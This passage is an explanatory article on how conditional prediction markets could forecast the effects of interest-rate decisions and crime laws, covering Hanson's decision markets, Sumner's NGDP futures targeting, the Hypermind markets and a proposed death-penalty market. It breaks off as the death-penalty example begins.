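# Using conditional markets to evaluate monetary and criminal policy before implementation

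## What is a conditional market, and how does its price become a policy estimate?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as next December's inflation rate or the winner of an election. Traders profit by being right, so people read the prices as forecasts. In a conditional market, the exchange cancels every trade and refunds the money unless a stated condition is met. When the condition is a policy choice, such as a rise in interest rates or a new gun law, the price is a forecast of what would follow if officials made that choice. If there is one such market for each of two options, both forecasting the same outcome, the difference between their prices, called the price gap, is an estimate of how much the choice affects that outcome before anyone has tried the policy. A set of conditional markets that covers all the options is called a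 decision market. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the idea in 1996.

### The one-dollar contract

The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. An exchange can create such contracts without risk by selling them in pairs for $1, with one contract paying $1 if inflation is below 3% in December and the other paying $1 if it is not. Exactly one will pay, so the pair is always worth $1, and a trader can keep one and sell the other. In an interview for the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagined a similar contract that pays $10 and that traders can buy at $3.30 or sell at $3.20. Traders expect to gain by buying if they think the chance of the event is clearly above 33%, and by selling if they think it is clearly below 32%. The price settles where neither group wants to push it further, so a price of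 about 33% of the payout can be read as a probability of about 33%.

Attitudes to risk make it harder to read a price as a probability. A contract that pays out in a recession pays when money is scarce, so people may pay more for it than its odds justify, as they do for insurance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, ignore this problem because the sums at stake are usually small, though they acknowledge that price and probability can differ when an event is correlated with traders' wealth. Inflation and unemployment are correlated with wealth in this way, so the assumption is weaker for a large market on monetary policy than for a small one on film awards.

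Traders also disagree, and the price need not be the average of their opinions. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) worked out an extreme case in which every trader is indifferent to risk and stakes a whole fixed budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of $0.33, a dollar buys three contracts on the event but only one and a half against it, so the market balances only if twice as many people bet against the event as for it. In general, the price *p* equals the share of traders who put the event's probability above *p*, and their mean belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². Manski applied this to a contract on the fall of Saddam Hussein, which traded at 0.75 in October 2002. The traders' mean belief could have been anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94.

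Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with a model of more cautious traders, who value an extra dollar less the richer they are (utility is the logarithm of wealth). At price *p*, someone with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys *y*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] contracts. At a given price, demand rises linearly with the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when *p* is the mean belief, weighted by wealth. Under other common assumptions about risk, price and mean belief differed by about a percentage point or less when opinions were moderately spread. The difference was generally very small for prices between $0.20 and $0.80 and grew as prices approached $0 or $1.

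Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) gave a shorter answer, which was that the price doesn't have to equal the average belief to be useful. It only has to predict the event well, and Manski had not shown that any other way of combining opinions predicts better. This seems the right test for someone choosing a policy. They need to know whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time, and only a track record can show that.

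### Probability, mean and median

A central bank may want to know more than whether inflation will pass some threshold. Wolfers and Zitzewitz distinguish three types of contract, which differ in what traders bid on and in what the result measures. Applied to inflation, they look like this:

| Contract | Terms | What traders bid on | What the market gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | Pays $1 if inflation exceeds 3% | The price | A probability |
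| Linear index | Pays 1 cent for each tenth of a point of inflation | The price | The mean |
| Spread | Costs $1, pays $2 if inflation exceeds a cutoff | The cutoff | The median |

An index contract at 27 cents implies expected inflation of 2.7%. The spread contract gives the median because an even-money bet is fair only when the outcome is as likely to fall above the cutoff as below it. If the contract instead costs $4 and pays $5, the cutoff moves to a level that traders think inflation has an 80% chance of exceeding.

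Combinations of contracts show how unsure traders are. A row of winner-take-all contracts, at 2%, 2.5%, 3% and so on, gives probabilities across nearly the whole range of possible inflation rates. Adding a second index contract that pays according to the square of inflation gives some of the same information with fewer contracts. If the ordinary index implies a mean of 2.7 and the squared one a mean of 8.29, the standard deviation is √(8.29 − 2.7²), or one percentage point. Two policies can have the same expected inflation but very different risks of a bad year, which a linear index alone would not show.

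### Two routes to a conditional forecast

Hanson, in *Policy Markets*, the short web page of April 1996 that introduced the idea, described two ways to make a forecast depend on a decision. The exchange can call off bets when the decision goes the other way, or it can split each dollar into contracts on every combination of decision and outcome. In slides for a talk three years later, Hanson (1999), in *Decision Markets*, laid out the combinations for gun control and crime. Here is the same layout with invented prices:

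| | Less crime | More crime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control passes | $0.24 | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| Gun control fails | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Total | $0.54 | $0.46 | $1.00 |

Each of the four inner prices belongs to a contract that pays $1 if that combination comes true. Exactly one of them must, so the prices sum to $1. The top row gives a 40% chance that the law passes. The chance of less crime *if* it passes is the price of the contract on "law and less crime" divided by the price of the contract on "law": 0.24 / 0.40 = 60%. Without the law, the chance is 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. The price gap is ten percentage points in the law's favour. This gap alone doesn't establish the law's causal effect, because legislators may tend to pass such laws when crime is about to fall anyway.

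The refunded bet leads to the same number. Suppose a trader pays 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the law passes and crime falls, and refunds the 60 cents if the law fails. The trader could build an identical position from the contracts in the table by buying one unit of "law and less crime" for $0.24 and 0.6 units of "law fails" for 0.6 × $0.60 = $0.36, a total of 60 cents. This position pays $1 if the law passes and crime falls, nothing if the law passes and crime rises, and 60 cents if the law fails, which matches the refund. If the refunded bet traded at 65 cents instead, anyone could sell it, buy the matching package (now with 0.65 units of "law fails") for 63 cents, and keep two cents whatever happened. Such trades keep the prices from the two methods consistent.

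The arithmetic works for quantities as well as for yes-or-no events. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest a pair of contracts that would have paid the future price of oil, one if Saddam Hussein lost power within a year and the other if he stayed, with a refund if the condition was not met. They also give a real example from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that the University of Iowa runs for research. In January 2004 traders could buy a contract that paid a cent for each percentage point of the two-party vote that the Democrats won, provided that John Kerry was their nominee. It cost $0.344, and the matching contract on the Republican share cost $0.342. The two shares always add up to 100%, so the pair paid $1 if Kerry became the nominee, and its price of $0.686 implied a 68.6% probability that he would. Kerry's expected share of the vote, if nominated, was therefore 0.344 / 0.686,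 or 50.1%. The same calculation for John Edwards gave 0.082 / 0.148, or 55.4%, so a delegate who went by these prices alone would have chosen Edwards. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) presents Iowa's earlier conditional markets on the 1996 Republican nomination as a model for advising decisions.

Estimates for unlikely options are unreliable because dividing by a small probability magnifies small price errors. Wesley Clark had a 4.6% chance of the nomination and an expected share of 45.7%. Adding a tenth of a cent to the price of Clark's Democratic contract raises that estimate to 46.8%. The same increase raises Kerry's estimate only from 50.1% to 50.2%. A policy that nobody expects officials to adopt is therefore hard to evaluate this way.

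### Who takes the other side of the bet

A trade needs two parties, and a narrow policy question may attract only one. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes a case where a single person has information about an event and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. No one will make that person an offer, so an ordinary market cannot reveal what that person knows. Splitting every question by policy makes this problem worse because it spreads the same few traders over more contracts.

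The usual remedy is a market maker, a person or program that is always willing to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so that two people who arrive on different days can in effect trade with each other. Hanson's version is a program that displays a current probability and lets anyone change it. A trader who moves the figure from *p* to *r* receives *b* ln(*r*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and *b* ln[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)] if it does not, where the sponsor chooses *b*. With *b* = 100, a trader who moves the figure from 50% to 60% wins $18.23 if the event happens and loses $22.31 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects to gain about $2 from this move, and would expect to gain less by moving the figure to any other value.

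Each trader in effect settles up with the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor pays at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.31, however many people trade. In *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014* (2014), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Hanson describes this payment as a subsidy that gets the sponsor information in return. *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, which sets out the formulae, reports that Microsoft has used the design for many markets.

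### Advice or decision

Officials can treat such prices as advice, weigh them alongside staff forecasts and their own judgement, and overrule them. Hanson's better-known proposal, futarchy, would make the market's verdict binding. *Futarchy* describes a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure and the environment. Speculators then bet on what that measure will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if the proposal fails. If the forecast with the proposal is clearly higher, the proposal becomes law. Hanson told the Cato Institute that he wants small trials before a national government tries the system, and some cryptocurrency firms already make governance decisions this way.

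Hanson recalled in *My Best Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2026) that the proposal grew out of two older ideas. One is that speculative markets gather information well. The other, from decision theory, is that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a choice. Around 1988 he imagined bets on whatever pundits argue about. By 1996 he thought the most valuable markets would forecast the results of particular decisions.

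Hanson's June 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "FED raise rates" among the decisions such markets could inform, along with moving troops and dismissing a chief executive, and list unemployment among the outcomes. The slides also name three problems. Selection bias arises when the people deciding know things that traders do not, interested parties may trade to push a price their way, and many markets will be too thin to produce a useful price. Hanson judged selection bias to be uncommon and proposed addressing it by letting insiders trade and setting a clear date for the decision. For thin trading, he proposed an automated market maker. A year later, a political uproar led the Pentagon to drop a plan for markets on the Middle East, so these solutions were not tested publicly.

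### Could a price beat a committee?

Much of the argument for markets starts from the limits of any one group of experts. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, monetary policy is especially suited to markets because central bankers face a "knowledge problem": the relevant facts are scattered across the economy, and the models that should combine them are poor. A market lets anyone with relevant information trade on it, whatever their credentials. Mistakes cost traders money, so people who know little tend to stay out or lose their stake. The market's forecast also changes within minutes of news, while a committee may meet every six weeks.

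Prediction markets have a good forecasting record. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, Iowa market prices in the final week before the four presidential elections from 1988 to 2000 missed the vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the last Gallup poll. Internal markets at Hewlett-Packard forecast printer sales better than the company's official forecasts six times out of eight. Hanson's 2006 chapter *Decision Markets for Policy Advice* states that markets had done at least as well as competing forecasts in every direct field comparison up to then.

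On economic statistics, though, markets have mostly forecast about as well as professionals, not better. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared a market in economic data releases with the average of some 50 professional forecasters. Over 16 monthly reports on US employment, the market missed by 72,200 jobs on average and the professionals by 71,100. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (2026), Diercks, Katz and Wright studied Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. Its interest-rate forecasts were "roughly consistent" with those of professionals in a New York Fed survey, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026). Diercks and colleagues value the prices because they update continuously and show a full range of probabilities. These are advantages over a quarterly survey, but they don't make the forecasts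 more accurate. Nearly all of this record also concerns plain forecasts, so it is weak evidence that markets can predict how unemployment would differ under a policy that officials may never adopt.

*Prediction Markets and Law* (Allensworth, 2009), the most direct attack, published in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that markets fail in exactly the cases where law most needs a forecast. They do badly when the key facts are secret, when the event depends on one person's choice, and when it is a rare catastrophe. Hours before President Bush nominated John Roberts to the Supreme Court in 2005, traders were paying 80 cents on the dollar for contracts on Edith Clement and about two cents for contracts on Roberts. In May 2003, prices implied nearly an 80% chance that the United States would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq by September. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Allensworth cites,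 suspected that such prices merely reflect what traders have read in the newspapers.

Allensworth concedes that one miss proves little, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Across many questions on Google's internal markets, events priced at 80% happened roughly 80% of the time, according to the project's manager. There is stronger evidence for the complaint about rare events. In July 2003 traders on the Tradesports exchange were bidding $5 for a contract that paid $100 if the S&P 500 ended the year below 600. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated from Chicago option prices that the contract was worth about $1. A small market is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a rate rise sets off a banking crisis.

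Allensworth concedes that markets work when information is widely spread and not closely guarded, when the event is the sum of many people's actions, and when everyone can agree on what happened. Inflation, unemployment and a city's homicide count fit that description fairly well. The decision to raise rates or pass a law does not, because it is made by a few people who may keep their intentions to themselves. Dividing by the price of the policy contract means the user does not have to forecast that decision correctly, but it does not show what the decision would reveal about the state of the economy.

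A harder problem in both fields is that the knowledge may not exist. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that markets are unlikely to perform well where there is little useful information to gather, and they suspect this is why markets were wrong about Iraq's weapons. Sales staff at Hewlett-Packard knew about their own customers, but if nobody has good evidence on how a quarter-point rise in interest rates changes unemployment, or how a sentencing law changes the murder rate, a market can only average people's guesses.

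## How would a market on an interest-rate decision work?

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about every six weeks to set the federal funds rate, the US policy rate. It usually leaves the rate unchanged or moves it by a quarter of a percentage point (25 basis points). An exchange could run a decision market on one of these meetings with contracts much like those that already trade. The main difficulty is that a single quarter-point move has a small effect on the economy, perhaps too small to show up in prices, so a useful market may have to compare whole paths of rates or rules for setting them. In a rival family of proposals, the central bank names the outcome it wants and traders' bets set the policy.

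### Three branches for one meeting

Suppose an exchange lists three contracts before a meeting. One pays $10 for each percentage point of consumer price inflation over the next 12 months. The other two pay $10 for each percentage point of unemployment, one using the rate 12 months after the meeting and the other the rate after 24 months. Each contract trades separately in three branches, for a cut, a hold and a raise. Once the FOMC announces its decision, the exchange refunds the other two branches, and the remaining one pays out when the official figures appear. Here are some invented prices from the eve of the meeting:

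| | Cut | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the decision | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Inflation over 12 months | $27.20 | $27.00 | $26.80 |
| Unemployment after 12 months | $44.70 | $45.00 | $45.30 |
| Unemployment after 24 months | $43.50 | $44.00 | $44.50 |

The chances come from a separate set of $1 contracts on the decision itself. The other prices are forecasts multiplied by ten. If the FOMC holds, traders expect inflation of 2.70% and unemployment of 4.40% two years later. If it cuts, they expect 2.72% and 4.35%. The price gap between cutting and holding therefore corresponds to 0.02 percentage points more inflation and 0.05 points less unemployment. The forecasts for a raise are the least reliable, because few people will study a bet that has a 97% chance of being refunded.

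The exchange has to decide some details in advance, such as whether a half-point cut needs its own branch and whether contracts settle on first or revised figures. It should also pay interest on deposits, since it may hold a stake for two years. Hanson recommends using the prices from just before the decision to guard against selection bias. After the announcement, the contract for the chosen rate becomes an ordinary forecasting contract, which traders can sell the same afternoon instead of waiting for it to settle.

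Kalshi already has most of what a conditional market on an interest-rate decision would need. Diercks and colleagues list contracts on unemployment dating from July 2021, annual inflation from November 2022 and individual FOMC decisions from May 2023, with a limit of up to $7 million on a trader's exposure in one market. But because these contracts are separate, their prices give the chance of a cut and the likely rate of inflation, but not the likely rate of inflation if there is a cut. Many of them also settle on the next monthly release, which is too soon for a change in the policy rate to have had much effect.

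### How much a quarter point changes

The gaps in the table are about the size that one of the Fed's own models implies. FRB/US is a large model of the US economy that Fed staff use for forecasting and for comparing policies. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *The FRB/US Model*, used it to simulate an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the policy rate. In one run, people forecast the future from average past patterns. In the other, they understand the whole model, including how the Fed will set rates from then on. The largest effects, in percentage points, were:

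| | Forecasts from past patterns | Full understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Expected policy rate after inflation, average over five years | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Output relative to its sustainable level | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Inflation | −0.08 | −0.02 |

A quarter-point rise would have about a quarter of these effects, so it would lower inflation by at most 0.02 points and output by at most 0.1%. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment moves about half as much as output, so it would rise by at most about 0.05 points. Brayton and colleagues describe the inflation effect as relatively small and attribute this to their price and wage data, which come from a period of low and stable inflation.

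The effects of larger rises can also be hard to see in the data. In 2013 Fed officials unintentionally pushed long-term interest rates up by a percentage point. Sinha and Smolyansky (2022) found no visible harm to the US economy, and output and employment matched or exceeded forecasts. Something else may have helped the economy that year, so this does not prove that the rise had no effect.

The contract can register a difference of 0.02 points, since at $10 a point a one-cent change in price represents a thousandth of a point of inflation. Trading costs are more of an obstacle. A 1% difference between the buying and selling prices of a $27 contract is 27 cents, more than the 20-cent gap between cutting and holding. An even bigger obstacle is the risk that other shocks will move inflation. When Brayton and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times with shocks drawn from the past, inflation three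 years ahead was between 1.1% and 2.9% in 70% of the runs. That range is 90 times as wide as the effect of a quarter-point move. It would be narrower at 12 months, but even a trader who knew the exact effect would win or lose mostly by luck. Selling right after the announcement avoids most of this risk, but then the trader profits only if the next buyer prices the effect correctly.

### Conditioning on a path or a rule

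A quarter-point move matters so little partly because the FOMC can reverse it six weeks later or follow it with five more. Spending and investment depend on longer-term interest rates, which depend on where people expect the policy rate to go. Economists at the Chicago Fed therefore describe policy using both today's rate and the path that financial markets expect. In both FRB/US runs, the policy rate initially rises by one point, but in the run where people forecast from past patterns, they expect the rise to last longer, and the effects on output and inflation are four times as large.

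Laforte and Roberts (2014), in *November 2014 update of the FRB/US model*, give the rule that sets the policy rate in such simulations:

*i*ₜ = 0.85 *i*ₜ₋₁ + 0.15 [*r* + *π*ₜ + 0.5(*π*ₜ − *π*\*) + *x*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ

Here *i* is the policy rate in a given quarter, *r* its normal level after inflation, *π* inflation over the past year, *π*\* the inflation target, *x* the output gap and *ε* the surprise. Because 85% of last quarter's rate carries over, a one-point surprise adds about half a point to the rate after a year (0.85⁴ = 0.52) and about a quarter of a point after two (0.85⁸ = 0.27), not counting the rate's response to the economy. The published effect of a one-point rise is the effect of this whole sequence of rates. A contract on one FOMC decision doesn't specify the later rates, so traders have to guess them.

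The exchange could instead base the condition on the path of the policy rate. Trades in one branch might stand only if the rate is at least 4% a year from now, and trades in another only if it is 3% or less. A full-point difference should have a larger effect. But traders would wait a year to learn which bets stand, and by then the FOMC would have chosen the rate in response to a year of news, which makes selection bias worse. If the condition used the path that FOMC members project on the day of the meeting, the exchange could settle it at once, although members could later change their minds.

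A rule has the advantage of stating in advance how the rate will respond to news. One branch could apply if the FOMC announces that it will follow the formula above for two years, and another if it announces a version with a stronger response to inflation. Fed staff already compare policies in roughly this way. They regularly report projections of the interest rate under simple rules and under "optimal control", which means calculating the rate path that best balances stated goals (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014, *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*).

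The FOMC is unlikely to choose any such branch, however. Fed officials have generally opposed rigid rules, as Scott Sumner (2016), an economist at the Mercatus Center, acknowledges in *Nudging the Fed Toward a Rules-Based Policy Regime*. The designer must therefore choose between the decisions made at ordinary meetings, which have small effects, and decisions that would have large effects but that the FOMC rarely makes.

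### The forecasts the Fed already publishes

The FOMC publishes forecasts alongside a path for the policy rate, but only for the policy it expects to follow. In December 2025 it cut the target range to between 3.5% and 3.75%. At that meeting it projected core inflation, which excludes food and energy, of 3.0% for 2025 and 2.5% for 2026, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Using Rules for Benchmarking* (2025). Nobody could work out from these figures what inflation would have been if the FOMC had held the rate.

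The projections also assume "appropriate" policy as each member defines it, so a member's long-range forecast partly reflects what that member wants. Sumner recounts that Ben Bernanke used this when some colleagues at the Fed resisted an explicit inflation target. Bernanke had each FOMC member forecast inflation three years ahead under appropriate policy, believing that markets would take the answers as the inflation rates the members considered right. A few years later the FOMC adopted a 2% target, roughly the average of those forecasts.

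Staff forecasts can use an interest-rate path that no official has endorsed. Gonzalez-Astudillo, for example, describes a 2015 forecast from another Fed model that used market expectations for the policy rate. Staff can also rerun a model under any path, and outsiders can do the same with FRB/US because the Fed has offered its code online since 2014.

A model can isolate a difference of a hundredth of a point without any trading noise, but the accuracy of the result depends on the equations. The inflation effect in FRB/US varies fourfold depending on an assumption about what people understand. In a revision of the model that Laforte and Roberts described some months later, the effect on output had hardly changed, but the effect on inflation faded sooner. A conditional market could add to the Fed's forecasts mainly by letting traders weigh several models against each other and against evidence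 that none of them includes.

### Letting traders choose the policy

Under Sumner's proposals, the Fed announces a target for nominal GDP, which is total spending in current prices, and traders' bets determine the policy that should achieve it, so there is no need to measure small gaps between forecasts. *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner 2013) uses a target of 3.65% growth over the next year. Each contract pays the ratio of next year's nominal GDP to this year's in dollars, so it pays $1.05 if growth is 5%. The Fed offers to buy or sell any number of contracts at $1.0365, which is what each will pay if growth is on target. Traders deposit about 10 cents per contract to cover possible losses.

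In one version, which is close to a decision market, the Fed holds a separate auction for each possible policy rate and fixes the price of a growth contract at its growth target. At a rate of 2%, most traders might expect growth above the target and want to buy. At 2.5%, most might expect growth below it and want to sell. If orders to buy and sell are about equal at 2.25%, the Fed sets the rate there, carries out the trades from that auction and cancels the others. The Fed is looking for the policy that traders expect to meet its target, whereas in an ordinary conditional market the price moves until it matches the forecast under a given policy.

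In the fuller version, nominal GDP futures targeting, the Fed lets the interest rate adjust as its dealings with traders change the monetary base, which consists of cash and the deposits that banks hold at the Fed. If traders expect nominal GDP to grow by only 2%, they sell contracts at $1.0365 that they expect to be worth $1.02, for an expected gain of 1.65 cents each. For every $1 of contracts they sell, the Fed automatically buys $1,000 of bonds with newly created money. The extra money raises expected spending, and traders keep selling until they expect growth of 3.65%. If they expect growth of 5%, they buy contracts instead, and the Fed sells $1,000 of bonds for every $1 they buy, which takes money out of the economy.

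Sumner explains the scheme as a series of changes to the FOMC. First the Fed would pay members according to how well their votes predicted whether spending would overshoot or undershoot its target. Then it would open the committee to anyone, and finally it would count the dollars staked rather than the number of votes.

Jackson and Sumner (2006), in *Velocity Futures Markets*, offered another design. They wanted to get round the circularity problem: if a central bank uses a forecast of its own target to keep the economy on target, the forecast stops moving and no longer tells it anything. Their contract depends on the ratio of next period's outcome to today's policy setting. If the outcome is nominal GDP and the setting is the monetary base, the ratio is the base's velocity, or the amount of annual spending per dollar of base money. The Fed divides its target by the velocity that traders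 forecast:

monetary base = target for nominal GDP / expected velocity

If the target for nominal GDP is $30 trillion and expected velocity is 6, the Fed supplies a monetary base of $5 trillion. If a banking scare makes people hoard cash and expected velocity falls to 5, the Fed raises the base to $6 trillion. The contract's price keeps moving with such news even if nominal GDP stays on target. Jackson and Sumner conclude that this weakens the case for central banks to rely on a detailed model of the economy.

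The division works only if velocity stays the same when the base changes, and it may not. Between December 1929 and December 1941, the US monetary base grew from $7.0 billion to $23.7 billion. By Sumner's own account, demand for base money rose so much in the 1930s that policy was still tight. Traders would therefore have to forecast velocity at the base the Fed is about to choose, so the design would again need something like the separate auctions.

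### Guardrails

Sumner later came to favour a looser arrangement, which he described in a February 2017 post on The Money Illusion, *What would happen if the Fed set a (positive) interest rate floor?*. The Fed would aim for 4% growth in nominal GDP and keep full control of interest rates and the money supply. But it would have to sell contracts to anyone who wanted to bet on growth above 5%, and buy them from anyone who wanted to bet on growth below 3%. If growth stayed between those limits, the Fed would make money on both kinds of bet, as Econlib's *Sumnerian luck* (2016) points out. If growth went outside them, the Fed would lose money to the traders who had predicted it.

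Sumner's main example is late 2008. In a 2017 Econlib post, Sumner argues that investors would have bet heavily on growth below 3% because they could already see the slump coming. Nominal GDP fell by roughly 3% from mid-2008 to mid-2009. A trader who sold at $1.03 would have owed only $0.97 and gained 6 cents, or 60% of a 10-cent deposit. Sumner expects that the prospect of losing money on these trades would have made the Fed act sooner. But when asked what happens if the Fed thinks the market is wrong, Sumner replied that it could carry on as before. The scheme therefore depends on officials minding the loss of public money, even though they can create it.

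Sumner's 2016 article describes a version without futures. The Fed would promise to bring nominal GDP back inside a band, perhaps 4% to 6% growth a year, and would narrow the band as it got used to the system. Both versions would help prevent a large mistake, but they wouldn't help the FOMC choose between a hold and a quarter-point cut, because traders would usually expect growth inside the band either way.

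### Objections to futures targeting

Several critics doubt that anyone would trade. If traders expect the system to work, they expect a contract bought at the target price to be worth that price on average, so they have no reason to buy it. One of Sumner's readers added that a profitable bet would lead the Fed to remove the profit. If someone saw that policy was too tight and sold contracts, the Fed would respond by loosening it. Sumner answered that copper trading has the same effect, since buying copper for delivery next year encourages mines to produce more, and that each trader is too small to notice it.

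This answers the worry about a single trader, but leaves open who would pay for the research if the profits disappear for everyone. Sumner proposes a subsidy to fund it. In one example, the Fed shares $100,000 among the holders of 50,000 contracts, which adds $2 to the return on each $100 deposit.

Sumner also argues that the market could work without any trades. Under the gold standard, the US Treasury offered to exchange gold for dollars at $20.67 an ounce, and that offer would have fixed the price even if nobody traded for a year. Similarly, an absence of bets would mean that nobody expects a miss large enough to be worth betting on. With a 10% deposit, an expected miss of two percentage points offers a return of 20%, which traders would be unlikely to ignore. But small errors would offer too little profit to be worth correcting. On the FRB/US figures, a quarter-point error in the policy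 rate changes total spending by little more than 0.1%, so a bet on it would return about 1%.

Another difficulty, raised by Roger Garrison and Lawrence White in 1997, is that traders do best to wait until the last minute, when they know most, while the Fed holds the price fixed. Sumner suggests a new contract every day, with a target one basis point higher than the last, which adds up to 3.65% over a year.

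A comment on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion (2012), raised the concern that policy would respond mechanically to noise. Because the Fed would hold the price fixed, changes in investors' moods would move the money supply instead. Sumner answers similar worries about market bubbles by pointing out that committees make mistakes too. On September 16, 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the FOMC kept its rate at 2%, partly for fear of inflation. That day, prices of inflation-protected bonds implied inflation of only 1.23% a year over the next five years, and by 2013 the actual average was about 1.4%. The example is fair, but Sumner picked it with hindsight, so it doesn't show how often bond markets do better than the FOMC.

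Manipulation might be cheap. If the Fed bought $1,000 of bonds for each dollar of contracts sold, someone who sold $1 million of contracts, with a deposit of about $100,000, would trigger $1 billion of bond purchases. The seller would lose only about $10,000 if growth then came in a full point above target. Sumner expects other traders to take the opposite side for profit, and suggests that the Fed could do the same when it suspects manipulation. Buying fewer bonds per dollar of contracts would make manipulation more expensive but expose the Fed to larger trading losses. Guardrails reduce the problem because the Fed can ignore one large trader.

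In *There Are Limits to What Monetary Policy Can Accomplish* (Cato Unbound, 2009), the economist James Hamilton made a more basic objection. He doubted that the Fed could have achieved any growth rate it wanted for the last quarter of 2008 by choosing the right policy in September. Sumner's scheme targets spending one year ahead, which gives policy more time to work, and is meant only to keep *expected* growth on target. Even so, if monetary policy is weaker than Sumner believes, traders could keep selling contracts while the Fed bought more and more bonds with little effect.

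Policymakers have not taken up the idea. When Sumner presented a similar plan at the New York Fed, people in the audience thought the Fed could manage policy just as well as the market. *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting* (Sumner, 2024) reports that no central bank had adopted a nominal GDP target of any kind as of late 2024.

### The Hypermind market

Supporters of the idea set up small markets in nominal GDP. The first ones on Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform, opened with a $10,000 donation from Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. The Money Illusion's *The Gabe Newell funded Hypermind NGDP market is up and running* reported an early forecast of 4.3% growth for the last quarter of 2014.

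The Mercatus Center then paid for two larger markets, which Sumner (2018) describes in *How Prediction Markets Can Improve Monetary Policy*. One covered growth from the first quarter of 2017 to the first quarter of 2018, and the other the following year. A contract was worth ten times the percentage growth rate. Traders used play money, and the most successful shared $70,000 in Amazon gift certificates across the two markets. In the first market, the forecast began at 3.3% in May 2017, soon rose to about 4% and reached nearly 4.8% by January 2018. The official figure, published in April, was 4.8%.

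By January, though, most of the year in question was over, and traders had official data for much of it. The earlier forecasts, made when a central bank could still have acted on them, were 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points too low. Some successful traders told the Mercatus Center that they had started from professional forecasts or the running growth estimates that the New York and Atlanta Feds publish. Others had looked at share prices and the recent corporate tax cut, and several had deliberately bet against the prevailing view.

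A later Hypermind market gave an early forecast of 3.05% nominal GDP growth for the year to the first quarter of 2021. In The Money Illusion's *Hypermind vs. the consensus of economic forecasters*, Sumner compared this with about 3.75% from a survey of economists, for a year ending one quarter earlier, and concluded that monetary policy was slightly too tight. The 0.7-point gap is larger than the reduction in nominal GDP that a one-point rise in the policy rate would cause in the FRB/US model. None of the Hypermind contracts depended on an FOMC decision, so their prices could suggest that spending would be too low but could not show how much a rate cut would raise it.

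## How would a market on a crime policy work?

A central bank that ran a conditional market could check its prices against staff forecasts, but officials who set crime policy have had much less forecasting to rely on. *Predicting Crime* (Henderson, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2010) is the main proposal for using markets to help them. It argues that markets are well suited to forecasting crime because the relevant information is plentiful, dispersed and hard to process, and it proposes several contracts that would show a governor what traders expect from a change in the law. These contracts work much like those on interest rates. However, crime statistics are less reliable than inflation figures for settling bets, so a good contract has to state exactly which statistic will be used.

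### Who has the information

Patrol officers, residents, emergency-room doctors, criminologists and criminals all know something about where crime is heading. Henderson and colleagues think little of this knowledge reaches the people who assign officers and set budgets. Informants take a risk by talking, and police receive more tips than they can sort. A city such as Chicago also has transit police, state police, the FBI and several other agencies, which may not share what they learn. A market would let all these people trade anonymously, and those who felt most confident could bet the most.

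Henderson and colleagues reviewed the research, spoke to officials at every level of government and concluded that probably nobody was forecasting crime rates in a serious, systematic way. New York's CompStat system compiled weekly maps and counts of recent crimes, but commanders relied on their own judgement to make predictions. Researchers had better tools, including a method that gave more weight to recent break-ins nearby. In one test on past burglaries around Liverpool, it would have predicted 62% of burglaries within two days, compared with 12% for ordinary maps of police beats. Henderson and colleagues knew of no police force that used it.

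According to Reason (2024), a 2009 conference paid for by the Justice Department's research arm helped launch predictive policing, in which software identifies places where crime is likely. This software helps a department decide where to send patrols, but it doesn't forecast how much crime the city would have under a different policy.

Forecasts of national crime rates are still rough. Wheeler (2023), in *forecasts need to have error bars*, used data up to 2020 to forecast a US violent crime rate of 418 per 100,000 people for 2025, with a range from 260 to 575. The actual rate was 328, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). That is within the range, but the range was wide enough to include a large rise too.

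In *Predicting Crime*, Henderson and colleagues cite a University of Iowa market as a model for crime markets. Medical workers bet on how widespread flu would be in the state, on a five-step scale. Two weeks ahead, the market picked the right step half the time and was never more than one step out. Medical workers see flu cases before the official figures appear, much as police officers and residents see burglaries. This is a good argument for a market on next month's burglaries, but a weaker one for a market on the death penalty, the paper's main example, because nobody can observe a murder that the death penalty deterred.

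### Three designs for a death-penalty moratorium

In the example, the governor of Illinois is considering a moratorium on the death penalty and wants to know how it would affect homicides. The simplest design uses four $1 contracts on policy and homicides in some future year, laid out like Hanson's on gun control:

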